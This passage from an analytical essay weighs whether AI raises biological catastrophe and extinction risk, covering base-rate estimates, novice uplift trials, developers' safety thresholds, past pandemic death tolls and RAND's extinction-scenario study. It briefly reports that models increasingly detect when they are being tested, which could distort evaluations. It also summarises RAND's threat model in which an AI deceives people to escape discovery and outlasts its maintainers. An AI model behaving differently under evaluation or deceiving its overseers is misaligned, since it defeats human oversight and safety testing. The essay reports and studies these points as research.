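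They treat war the same way, but with an exponent of −0.41 and a new war every two years. They assume that biological weapons would account for a tenth of the wars that killed more than five billion people, and that a tenth of those would end in extinction.

| Basis of the estimate | Chance per year | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | – | 2% (by 2100) |
| Dangerous research | 1 in 63 million to 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 |
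| Terrorism | 1 in 710,000 | 1 in 7,100 |
| War | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 20,000 |

The terrorism estimate looks too high even when checked against past attacks. If the 42 recorded incidents had followed the formula, about four of them would have killed at least 100 people each, but none did. The formula assumes that every attack kills somebody, but the count of one attack a year includes hoaxes, threats and attacks without casualties. Counting only the one fatal incident in those 43 years would lower the estimate about fortyfold. Power laws also often fail at the extremes, and nobody has data on attacks that killed anywhere near five billion people.

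Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that their results could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, but do not find this reassuring. When an estimated risk is tiny, doubt about the estimate leaves more room for the true risk to be higher than lower. They also say their historical data leave out the main source of future danger, technology that lets many more people build advanced weapons.

### Thorstad's objection and the replies

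Thorstad argues that Millett and Snyder-Beattie give little credible support for their numbers, and that many of these numbers are far below those used by writers worried about biological risk. Leading figures in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, put the chance of a biological existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1% to 3.3%. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is 1 in 30, more than 200 times the terrorism figure in the table. Apart from its survey, then, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's paper is poor support for an estimate like Ord's.

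He then reviews Ord's case in *The Precipice* and finds mostly facts that sceptics already accept, such as laboratory accidents, the Soviet programme and the falling cost of biotechnology. Ord asks what will happen when a group like Aum Shinrikyo can cause a global pandemic, and Thorstad answers that "questions are not arguments". He notes that the US government's study of dangerous research is about a thousand pages long and never mentions existential risk, and that its highest death toll is 80 million. He also cites Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who expect that any bioterrorist attack would probably use a flawed agent and crude methods, and would kill far fewer people than popular scenarios suggest.

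Steven Byrnes replied that Ord's estimate covers the period to 2100, and that amateur biology in 2085 could be much more dangerous than it was in 2023. Vasco Grilo, who shared the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, answered that vaccines and protective equipment will improve too, so the net effect is unclear. Byrnes is right that past failures cannot rule out future success. But his point also makes a figure as specific as 1 in 30 harder to justify, because nobody can have direct evidence about 2085 yet.

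Thorstad's claim that most experts are deeply sceptical of Ord's estimate is less well supported. Other readers objected that his evidence consisted of two papers, with seven authors in total, and a panel of four. They also noted that he had cited only part of the results of a forecasting tournament. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the tournament's superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, put the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 at 0.01%, while the biorisk experts put it at 1%.

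That 1% is not strong evidence for Ord either. According to *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, it came from 12 graduate students with backgrounds in synthetic biology, whom the organisers had selected partly because they were already concerned about existential risk. Neither side can therefore claim to represent the views of biologists in general.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad separately questions how much prevention is worth. Millett and Snyder-Beattie imagine spending $250 billion to reduce biological existential risk by 1%. With their power-law estimates, this would cost $18 to $50 per year of human life saved, assuming humanity would otherwise last another million years. Thorstad points out that it probably would not last nearly that long if other existential risks are as high as many people in the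 field believe. At a total risk of 20% per century, the cost would rise to between $7,100 and $20,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. The original figures would hold if the total risk were 1% per century.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog replied in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that such corrections lower the value of prevention by only a few orders of magnitude, which matters little if the future could contain an enormous number of people. This dispute affects how much to spend on prevention, but not the probability of a biological catastrophe.

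### Defences outside the AI system

Even if AI could give an attacker good advice, the attacker would still have to carry out the attack, and other defences might stop it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make this argument about misuse in general in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They doubt that developers can reliably train models to refuse harmful requests, because whether a request is harmful often depends on context that the model lacks. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email may not be able to tell whether it is for marketing or for stealing a password. They therefore want the main defences to be "downstream" of the model, such as filters that catch fraudulent emails on arrival.

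Downstream defences in biology include checks by laboratory suppliers, early outbreak detection, and the capacity to produce vaccines and protective equipment. These would also help against a natural pandemic or an attacker who never used AI. Thorstad cites evidence that public health measures in Wuhan and the surrounding province may have reduced COVID-19 cases 67-fold by the end of February 2020.

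But an email filter can miss some messages without disaster, whereas a single contagious outbreak could spread around the world. Biological defences therefore have to be much more reliable, and some are still weak. Thorstad agrees with Ord that the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, has a tiny staff and no effective way to monitor or enforce compliance. Narayanan and Kapoor give a good reason to strengthen such defences, but their argument is less reassuring where the defences do not yet exist.

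### How much the lack of a precedent proves

The Soviet programme ended in 1992 and Aum Shinrikyo's attacks in 1995, decades before capable AI systems were available. Their failures show that money and trained staff were not enough at the time, but they don't show whether the same resources would be enough with AI.

A few decades without a catastrophe are also weak evidence about rare events. If the chance of a biological catastrophe had been 1% every year since 1945, there would still have been a 44% chance of 81 years without one. No two countries have fought a nuclear war in that time, yet few people conclude that nuclear arsenals are safe. The dozens of failed or minor biological attacks are more informative, because they show what happened when people tried. They are good evidence about attackers with similar skills and tools.

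The sceptics' case is also stronger for extinction than for mass death. In the calculation based on dangerous research, Millett and Snyder-Beattie put the chance of an existential catastrophe at no more than 1 in 12,500 per century. Yet the same calculation implies a yearly chance of 0.008% to 0.4% that deliberate misuse of such research would start a global pandemic, or about 0.8% to 33% over a century. The government study estimated that an influenza outbreak from a laboratory could kill between 4 million and 80 million people. The higher figure is about half the number that the explosions would kill in the largest India-Pakistan war that Xia and colleagues modelled.

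## How much AI helps someone who wants a biological weapon

Amodei fears that AI will give a disturbed loner the skills of a trained biologist, while sceptics think much of that skill can be learned only through practice. Researchers can partly test this by asking novices to do laboratory work with or without AI. In the largest trial so far, AI helped novices a little at most. But the novices used models from mid-2025, which often gave wrong advice, and newer models no longer make some of those mistakes. There is less evidence about how much AI helps experts, who could do more damage.

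### Measuring uplift

A novice who completes a difficult experiment with a chatbot's help might have managed just as well with a search engine and some videos. Measuring uplift therefore requires a comparison group that tries the same task without AI. Researchers assign people to the two groups at random, so that the groups are unlikely to differ much in ability. They can then divide the success rate with AI by the success rate without it.

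That ratio can mislead when success is rare. The uplift is twofold whether AI raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2% or an expert's from 30% to 60%, but the expert's gain is 300 times as large in absolute terms.

The answer also depends on what the comparison group may use. In an Amazon-led study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), the comparison group could use ordinary internet search. OpenAI's safety framework compares models with the tools available in 2021, before most people had tried a chatbot, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection compares its model Beam with Kimi K3, another company's model. A new model could offer a large uplift over the tools of 2021 and almost none over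 a rival that people already have. The first comparison would help show how far AI as a whole has changed the danger, and the second would help show whether releasing one more model adds to it.

AI seems to help most with work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices using large language models (LLMs), the AI behind chatbots, with novices using only the internet on eight sets of biological problems. The novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that experts had taken. The LLMs often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting everything they could from the AI. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the best models scored about 52% by April 2026, according to Anterola's team,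 while experts scored about 22%.

Planning an attack is harder than answering questions, and AI has helped less with it. Gupta and colleagues had one group write plans without AI and another with it. A third group wrote plans without AI on the first day and revised them with AI on the second, which let the team separate help in making a plan from help in improving one. For the biological scenarios, the participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the subject. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. They sometimes rated the model's instructions as highly as an expert's, but the team confirmed that AI gave material help only with radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material, and not with biological ones.

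Two other planning trials found little benefit from AI. Gupta and colleagues describe one by RAND in which 15 teams planned biological attacks. AI made no significant difference to how workable the plans were, but the models dated from the summer of 2023. Reflection's trial of Beam, published in November 2026, was small, and the company concluded that Beam gave novices no material uplift. Companies that develop AI ran two of these three trials, which is a good reason for outsiders to repeat them.

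### The trial with 153 novices

A plan that looks workable to a specialist can still fail when the person who wrote it tries to carry it out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, therefore tested people in a physical laboratory. Most of the team works at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, four-fifths of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters, so refusals should have had little effect on the result.

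All participants could use harmless stand-ins to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and the judges did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is too small to suggest that AI made people worse at the work, because two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. On the individual tasks, the clearest difference was in keeping cells alive and growing, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time, so it narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was slightly wider and met that standard, but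 this comparison is less reliable because it leaves out people who dropped out.

Because so few people finished, the team also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% chance that the true figure lay between 0.74 and 2.62. A figure below 1 would mean that AI reduced success, and they put the chance that AI helped at 85.5%. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

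The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a large uplift from those models, but poor evidence that there was none. Hong's team had expected 18.8% of people to finish the core sequence without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rates they actually got, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site draws much the same conclusion in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, saying the result gives it "some confidence there was not a large effect".

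People with AI also got further before they failed. On 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked within the tasks, the AI group had a higher completion rate. The AI group also succeeded at the cell task about six days sooner on average. This matters because a real attacker would not have to stop after eight weeks, and someone who has reached a late step may be more likely to finish eventually.

Participants with access to AI did not always use it well. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, even though a picture of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. On the cell task, the heaviest users did no better than the others. The groups with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would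 have helped.

The conditions were easier than an attacker's in that participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project. They were harder in that participants could not ask anyone for help or study at home. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate of what the best models could do.

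### Bad advice and unskilled hands

Some readers took the trial as proof that the need for tacit knowledge protects the world from novices, and the original figures for one task supported them. Before the practical work on that task, participants had to choose the right materials from a list, which they could do on a computer. Hong's team counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of those 56 succeeded at the task. The other 44 seemed to have known what to use but failed in the practical work.

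*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Many participants had requested several materials, only some of them correct. In their final attempts, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials and another four used the wrong method. The other 29 had an approach that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate at the practical stage was therefore as high as 41%, not the 21% the original figures implied.

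The 41% success rate among the 29 people who chose correctly may overstate how often a typical novice would succeed with good advice, since those 29 may also have been the most capable. Seventeen of them still failed, probably many for lack of practical skill. But bad advice had already stopped about half of the original 60 before practical skill could matter.

Bad advice is also the easier problem for developers to fix. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered and cope better with poorly worded questions. The researchers expect that a new trial could find more uplift. This is plausible, but correct answers in a researcher's tests don't show that a model helps novices in practice. No randomised laboratory trial of 2026 models had reported results by November 2026, and Reflection's laboratory trials were still at an early stage.

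An earlier pilot found a wider gap between the groups but is much weaker evidence. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave a common, safe laboratory exercise to ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience. Three of the five with AI finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. With groups this small, chance alone would favour the AI group by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

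Everyone who failed could try again, and four of the five people with AI had finished by the end. The paper reports that three finished without AI, although the attempts it describes add up to two. Specialists also helped people who got stuck, which makes it harder to tell what the AI contributed. Romero-Severson and colleagues say only that their results are consistent with uplift.

While designing the study, the researchers saw a version of ChatGPT that could process video and audio often tell volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The problem seemed to go away when they switched to another version. A result about what AI cannot do in a laboratory may therefore no longer hold once a new model is released.

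### Experts and states

Novices are not the people most likely to cause the worst biological catastrophes. Biologists have told Smith that they worry more about experienced researchers, who can already do much of the work. Experts can also ask a model better questions and recognise wrong answers. Hong's team suggests this may explain why AI has helped trained scientists more than it helped the novices in their study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, also concludes that uplift may depend on how much the user already knows.

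Anterola and colleagues treat a biological attack as a chain of stages and multiply the chances of success at each one. Some stages depend mainly on information, where AI already helps a great deal, and others on practical skill or physical materials. An invented example shows why the same help can matter more when an expert receives it. Suppose a project has three stages that depend on information and three that depend on practical skill, and that everyone has a 50% chance at each information stage.

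| | Chance at each practical stage | Chance of finishing without AI | Chance if AI makes the information stages certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5% | 1 in 64,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Expert | 60% | 2.7% | 21.6% |

AI makes both people eight times as likely to finish. The expert now has a better than one-in-five chance, but the novice will still almost certainly fail. If robots or better guidance raised the novice's chance at each practical stage from 5% to 20%, the novice would succeed once in 125 attempts. Anterola's team thinks automation is already lowering these practical barriers. They add that simply multiplying the chances for each stage understates the risk when there is more than one way to complete a stage.

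Most published results for experts come from Anthropic, which has compared experts' written protocols with and without its models. Anterola and colleagues report an uplift of 1.82 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and 1.97 times with Claude Opus 4.5 that November, just short of a warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was slightly less helpful and made more critical errors. Anthropic gave no confidence intervals for these small trials, so the rise and the fall could both be due to chance. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which could also distort their scores. In the April 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, no plan both showed a large uplift and looked likely to succeed.

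These are still judgements about documents. Hong's and Romero-Severson's teams recruited novices, so their trials cannot show how much AI helps a trained biologist in the lab. AI could help experts less than novices, because experts need less advice, or more, because they can act on the advice.

Nobody can run a randomised trial to measure how much AI would help a state build a biological weapon. A government programme already has trained staff, laboratories and time, so it has less to gain than a novice from basic advice. It could gain more from AI that speeds up research or designs new pathogens. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) reports that scientists have already used AI to design working viruses, though these infect bacteria and not humans. This kind of help matters most for existential risk, because no known disease combines the worst features of all known diseases. But if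 Esvelt is right that powerful states have little use for a pandemic weapon, making one easier to develop would not give them much more reason to do so.

### The developers' thresholds

AI developers have set their own thresholds for dangerous biological help, and a model that reaches one is supposed to get stronger safeguards. Developers report their conclusions about each new model in system cards, which describe how they tested it. The table gives the thresholds as Anterola and colleagues record them. Google DeepMind's threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic's thresholds also cover chemical weapons.

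| Threshold | Who gets the help | What they could do with it | Developer's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Treated as crossed since Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Groups such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources | Make and use new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Not crossed by Claude Opus 4.7 or Mythos Preview (April 2026) |
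| OpenAI High | Novices | Create known biological or chemical threats | GPT-5 (2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) treated as High |
| OpenAI Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete all the engineering without a human | Ruled out for GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
| Google DeepMind uplift level 1 | People or groups with low to medium resources | Cause additional harm "at severe scale" | Not reached by Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) |

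A developer can treat a threshold as crossed without having shown that it was. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could help a novice create a biological threat, but applied the safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic also calls its decision on CB-1 precautionary, and says it is hard to be confident whether a model crosses that threshold. These decisions are compatible with Hong's result, because a developer may be unable to rule out dangerous help even when a trial finds little sign of it.

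Whether a model has crossed a threshold also depends on how the developer interprets it. Anthropic acknowledges that on a literal reading of its CB-2 threshold, Claude Opus 4.7 and "many models already" give significant help to people working on new weapons. It argues that this reading does not match the danger it had in mind, and expects to revise the wording. That may be reasonable, but outsiders cannot easily check a threshold if the developer decides what it means after testing the model. Anterola and colleagues want developers to agree on common measurements, though they conclude there is too little evidence to set a numerical limit for biology yet.

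None of these thresholds marks extinction. CB-2 has the most severe description in the table, which refers to damages "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". Suppose COVID-19 killed 20 million people and a new weapon could cause a pandemic ten times as deadly. That pandemic would kill 200 million people, or about 2.4% of humanity, and would surely count as "far beyond" COVID-19, but eight billion people would survive. CB-2 would also cover an event that killed everyone, but a model crossing the threshold would not show that such an event had become possible.

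The lower thresholds may not imply a global catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues note that under laws in California and New York, a risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. Gupta's team asked for plans that would cause at least 100 casualties. Bostrom and Cirkovic's marker for a global catastrophe is ten million deaths, 100,000 times as many. A developer that warns of "catastrophic" biological misuse may therefore mean something much closer to a large terrorist attack than to a nuclear war.

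### From the laboratory to an outbreak

Success in a laboratory trial does not measure how many people an attack would kill. Anterola and colleagues write the yearly risk as

risk = N × P × H,

where N is the number of attacks attempted in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the harm that a successful attack does. Hong's trial concerns only part of P, because producing a virus is not the whole of an attack. If AI made every attempt 1.42 times as likely to succeed and changed nothing else, the risk would rise by 42%. But if AI also persuaded ten times as many people to try, it would rise about fourteenfold. A trial cannot measure that change, since its participants are volunteers whom researchers pay to attempt harmless tasks.

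Anthropic has acknowledged that some users asked its model how to make dangerous pathogens, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026).

Forecasters also expect an outbreak to depend on much more than laboratory skill. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they judged that an outbreak caused by humans would be twice as likely if a repeat of Hong's trial found a fivefold uplift. These are only informed guesses. Before they learned the results of the original trial, superforecasters and experts had predicted that 27% of novices would finish with AI and 12% without it, so they had overestimated both the novices' skill and the AI's help.

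The most useful next step is to repeat the trial with current models and more people. By a standard calculation, researchers would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. They should also train the participants to use the models well and give them more than eight weeks. If novices with AI then finished several times as often as the others, sceptics could no longer rely so heavily on the argument about tacit knowledge. If the two groups again did about equally well, Amodei's fear about the disturbed loner would look much less urgent, at least for those models.

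A laboratory trial with trained biologists, again using harmless stand-ins, would give more direct evidence about the largest harms. If AI helped them a lot, that would be worrying even if novices still failed, because trained biologists already have most of the skills they would need. If it helped them little, anyone who thinks AI has already made an extreme pandemic more likely would have to explain who it was helping.

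Such trials are affordable. Hong's trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as building a leading set of biological test questions, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. If costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, a trial with 700 people would cost about $9 million. Time is a harder constraint than money. Hong's trial took four people more than a year, and by the time the results appeared in February 2026, Anthropic alone had released two newer Opus models. METR thinks teams can now work faster without being less rigorous, because they have learned how to run these trials.

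## Whether a pandemic could kill nearly everyone

Suppose someone overcomes all these obstacles and starts a worldwide outbreak. Amodei expects a major attack could kill millions, while in Smith's story 90% of humanity dies. Past pandemics give some idea of the possibilities between those figures, though their death tolls are uncertain.

### The death tolls of past pandemics

The Black Death is usually said to have killed half of Europe's population, about 50 million people, in roughly five years. Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues (2022), in *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe*, explain that historians studied a few well-documented places and assumed that the rest of Europe suffered equally. Many of the records come from crowded towns, although at least three-quarters of the people in every region lived in the countryside. The team tested the assumption with pollen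 from 261 lakes and wetlands in 19 modern countries, because fields turn back into forest when nobody is left to farm them. Cereal farming shrank in southern Sweden but grew in Poland. The plague seems to have devastated some of the 21 regions studied and had little effect on others. Pollen is evidence of farming, not deaths, so it cannot provide a new death toll, but half now looks more like the toll in badly hit regions than the average for the continent.

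*Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) combines 119 regional estimates and concludes that the population of the Americas fell from about 60.5 million in 1492 to 6 million by 1600, a loss of 90%. If the world had about 500 million people in 1500, the loss was roughly a tenth of humanity. However, nobody took a census before the epidemics, and other estimates of the loss range from 40% to 95%.

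At least eight diseases, arriving over more than a century, caused this together with war, slavery and famine. If eight epidemics in a row each killed 30% of the people still alive, about 6% would remain (0.7^8 ≈ 0.058). Some single epidemics killed far more than 30%, and Koch and colleagues list one in Mexico in the 1540s that killed 80%.

Estimates of deaths from the 1918 influenza range from 17.4 million to 100 million, or about 1% to 5.4% of the people then alive, according to Our World in Data's *The Spanish flu* (2020). The lowest estimate comes from the Dutch research institute Nivel, which relied on death records from the time. Its *The 1918 influenza pandemic resulted in less than 20 million global deaths* (2018) calls anything above 25 million unrealistic. But such records can miss most of the deaths. In Japan they imply that fewer than 0.9% of people died, whereas *Deaths Associated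 with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan* (Chandra, 2013) used population counts and found a loss of about 3.7%. If records elsewhere in Asia were as poor, Nivel's total is too low.

Records of COVID-19 are much better, but most of its death toll is also an estimate. The World Health Organization estimates that there were 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, according to Down To Earth's *COVID-19* (2026). Excess deaths are those beyond the number expected in normal times. Countries reported only 7.0 million deaths from the disease. The larger figure includes people who died of other causes because health systems could not treat them.

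The last column of the table gives each share as a number of people in today's population of 8.2 billion. It shows the scale of each event and is not a forecast of what the same disease would do now.

| Event | Population affected | Share killed | Same share today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1347–1352 | Europe | Often put at 50%, probably less | Up to 4.1 billion |
| Epidemics and conquest, 1492–1600 | The Americas | 90% (estimates from 40% to 95%) | 7.4 billion (3.3 to 7.8 billion) |
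| Influenza, 1918–1920 | World | 1% to 5.4% | 78 to 448 million |
| COVID-19, 2020–2023 | World | 0.3% | 23 million |

The two highest shares are for continents, and the highest resulted from a century of repeated epidemics among people under attack, millions of whom still survived. In *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of the research, the Cambridge scholar Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that he knows of no credible work showing how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. Disease contributed to only 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008.

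This record is weaker evidence about engineered diseases, because nobody designed the diseases in it to kill. The American epidemics also struck people who had no immunity because they had never been exposed to the diseases, and the whole world might likewise lack immunity to a new pathogen.

### Multiplying infections by fatality

The number of people a disease kills, D, is

D = P × I × F,

where P is the population, I is the share who become infected, and F is the share of infected people who die. Historians often know D better than I or F. Humphreys (2018), in *The influenza of 1918*, writes that the virus infected nearly everyone alive, while *Reviewing the History of Pandemic Influenza* gives a figure of over half. If 50 million people died, F was about 2.7% if everybody caught it and 5.5% if half did.

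If a disease infects 90% of today's population and kills half of those it infects, about 3.7 billion people die. The survivors are the 820 million people who never caught it and the 3.7 billion who recovered. To come close to causing human extinction, a disease would have to infect nearly everyone and kill nearly everyone it infects.

| Infected | Die if infected | Dead | Never infected | Recovered |
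|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 82 million | 4.1 billion | 4.02 billion |
| 90% | 50% | 3.69 billion | 820 million | 3.69 billion |
| 90% | 99% | 7.31 billion | 820 million | 74 million |
| 99% | 99% | 8.04 billion | 82 million | 81 million |
| 99.99% | 99.99% | 8.198 billion | 820,000 | 820,000 |

From the second row to the third, the disease becomes almost always fatal, but the 820 million people it never reached are still alive. The 4.5 billion survivors in the second row are about 900,000 times as many as the 5,000 who would be left if about 99.99994% of humanity died. Even a disease that killed everyone it infected would leave 8.2 million people alive if it missed one person in a thousand.

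Epidemics tend to miss people even when nobody takes precautions. In the simplest mathematical model, the share infected by the end satisfies

I = 1 − e^(−R × I),

where R is the number of people each case infects at the start and e is about 2.718. If R is 2, about 80% of people catch the disease, and if R is 3, about 94% do. The rest escape because, as more people recover or die, those still infected meet fewer people who can catch it. The model assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, which makes it a poor guide to people on a remote island. It also assumes that nobody changes their behaviour.

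However, the formula for D leaves out people who die because others are sick. In the Americas, families starved when too few people were well enough to bring in the harvest, and the sick died for lack of nursing. A modern pandemic could also cause the loss of food, water and power that Esvelt fears, and ÓhÉigeartaigh describes work by Gopal and colleagues on how civilisation could collapse in this way. Total deaths could then be well above P × I × F, though people with their own food and water would be partly protected from these indirect effects too.

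### Isolation, immunity and medicine

The simplest defence is to stay away from infected people, which many would do out of fear even without government orders. Koch and colleagues mention that people in the Americas did not know about quarantine, and that some carried disease further as they moved away from the Europeans. People today know far more about how infections spread and could hear of an outbreak on another continent before it reached them. Early warning would help much less if a disease spread widely before anyone noticed it.

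Distance alone does not protect people from a pandemic. The 1918 influenza reached the Alaskan wilderness and Samoa, and Our World in Data cites reports that it killed 90% of some Alaskan populations and 25% of Samoa's. Remote people can be more vulnerable once a disease arrives, since they may have little immunity or medical care. The 25% figure is for Western Samoa. Nearby American Samoa had no influenza deaths because it closed its ports to ships and their passengers in time.

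Extinction would require every attempt at isolation to fail. Suppose that 1,000 communities of 5,000 people cut themselves off, and that each has only a 1% chance of keeping the disease out. Together they would hold five million people, less than 0.1% of the world's population. On average, ten communities would succeed. If their chances are independent, the probability that all 1,000 fail is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000.

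The communities' chances of survival would not be independent, because they could all fail for the same reason if none knew about the disease until it had spread everywhere. Many would also depend on fuel, medicine or food from outside and might have to choose between hunger and contact with strangers. A disease that disappeared when it ran out of people to infect would be much easier to outlast than one that survived in animals or the environment.

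Immunity also differs from person to person. Older people did unusually well in the 1918 pandemic, possibly because an earlier influenza pandemic had given them some protection. With COVID-19, by contrast, the excess death rate was ten times higher among people aged 85 and over than among younger adults, according to NDTV Profit's *World Saw 22.1 Million Excess Deaths From All Causes During Covid-19 Pandemic* (2026). These differences make it hard for one disease to kill people of every age and medical history. An engineered disease might leave fewer people with immunity from earlier infections, but nobody knows whether it could overcome natural resistance in everyone.

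Treatment can reduce F. Many of the people who died in 1918, perhaps most, died of bacterial infections that followed the influenza, and there were no antibiotics to treat them. Vaccines can reduce both I and F, but in a fast pandemic most of the deaths could occur before vaccines are available.

Other equipment could protect people until then. In *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (2025), Patel, Milton and colleagues at RAND consider three kinds of outbreak: one that spreads very fast, one that infects much of the population before it causes symptoms, and one that persists in the environment. For the first, they propose reusable respirators for essential workers and equipment to clean the air where they work. For the second, they add routine genetic testing of wastewater from ten large American airports and of nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers, which could reveal an unfamiliar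 pathogen. For the third, which is the hardest, they suggest full protective suits and shelters with filtered air.

Patel and colleagues think that such defences are plausible and that a single government could afford many of them. They assume near-worst diseases but also a near-perfect response, in which officials act quickly and most of the public complies. COVID-19 is a reason to doubt that the response would be that good. They also expect that the worst future attacks "may approach" the harm done by history's worst plagues, including the Black Death and the epidemics in Mesoamerica. That would be a global catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war, but it would kill far less than 99.99994% of people.

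AI would probably help most with detection and medicine. The airport scheme would produce 145 billion short pieces of genetic sequence every day, and AI could help find the few that matter. It could also speed up the design of vaccines and drugs. It can do much less to increase respirator stockpiles or get people to wear respirators. Isolation, the defence that protects the last survivors, depends least on technology and hardly needs AI, which is reassuring about the risk of extinction. For everyone else, a vaccine that arrives a few months sooner could save hundreds of millions of lives.

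### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

RAND researchers have examined whether AI could overcome all these limits. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because they thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove the hypothesis by working out how an AI might kill everyone with nuclear weapons, disease or deliberate warming of the climate. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they assessed only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would want to.

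Vermeer and his colleagues found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads, Vermeer expects some people would survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. He says the fires could not produce as much ash as the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

The RAND team is less certain about disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. He still calls a pandemic a plausible extinction threat because he believes near-total lethality is probably achievable. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to infect them or kill them another way. The team's report is more cautious than his article. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out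 humanity* (2025) quotes the team as unable to determine whether a pandemic was likely to cause extinction, though they "cannot rule out the possibility".

Climate change posed the greatest challenge to their hypothesis. They think ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic the world makes each year, could leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The team calls this a true extinction threat, although they are unsure what AI would add to it. Making that much gas would also require a huge industrial effort that escaped international monitoring.

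They conclude that an AI would need four things to exterminate humanity:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people so that they help it and do not discover what it is doing;
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintain it are gone.

The fourth is especially demanding, since power stations and data centres would probably shut down long before the last people died.

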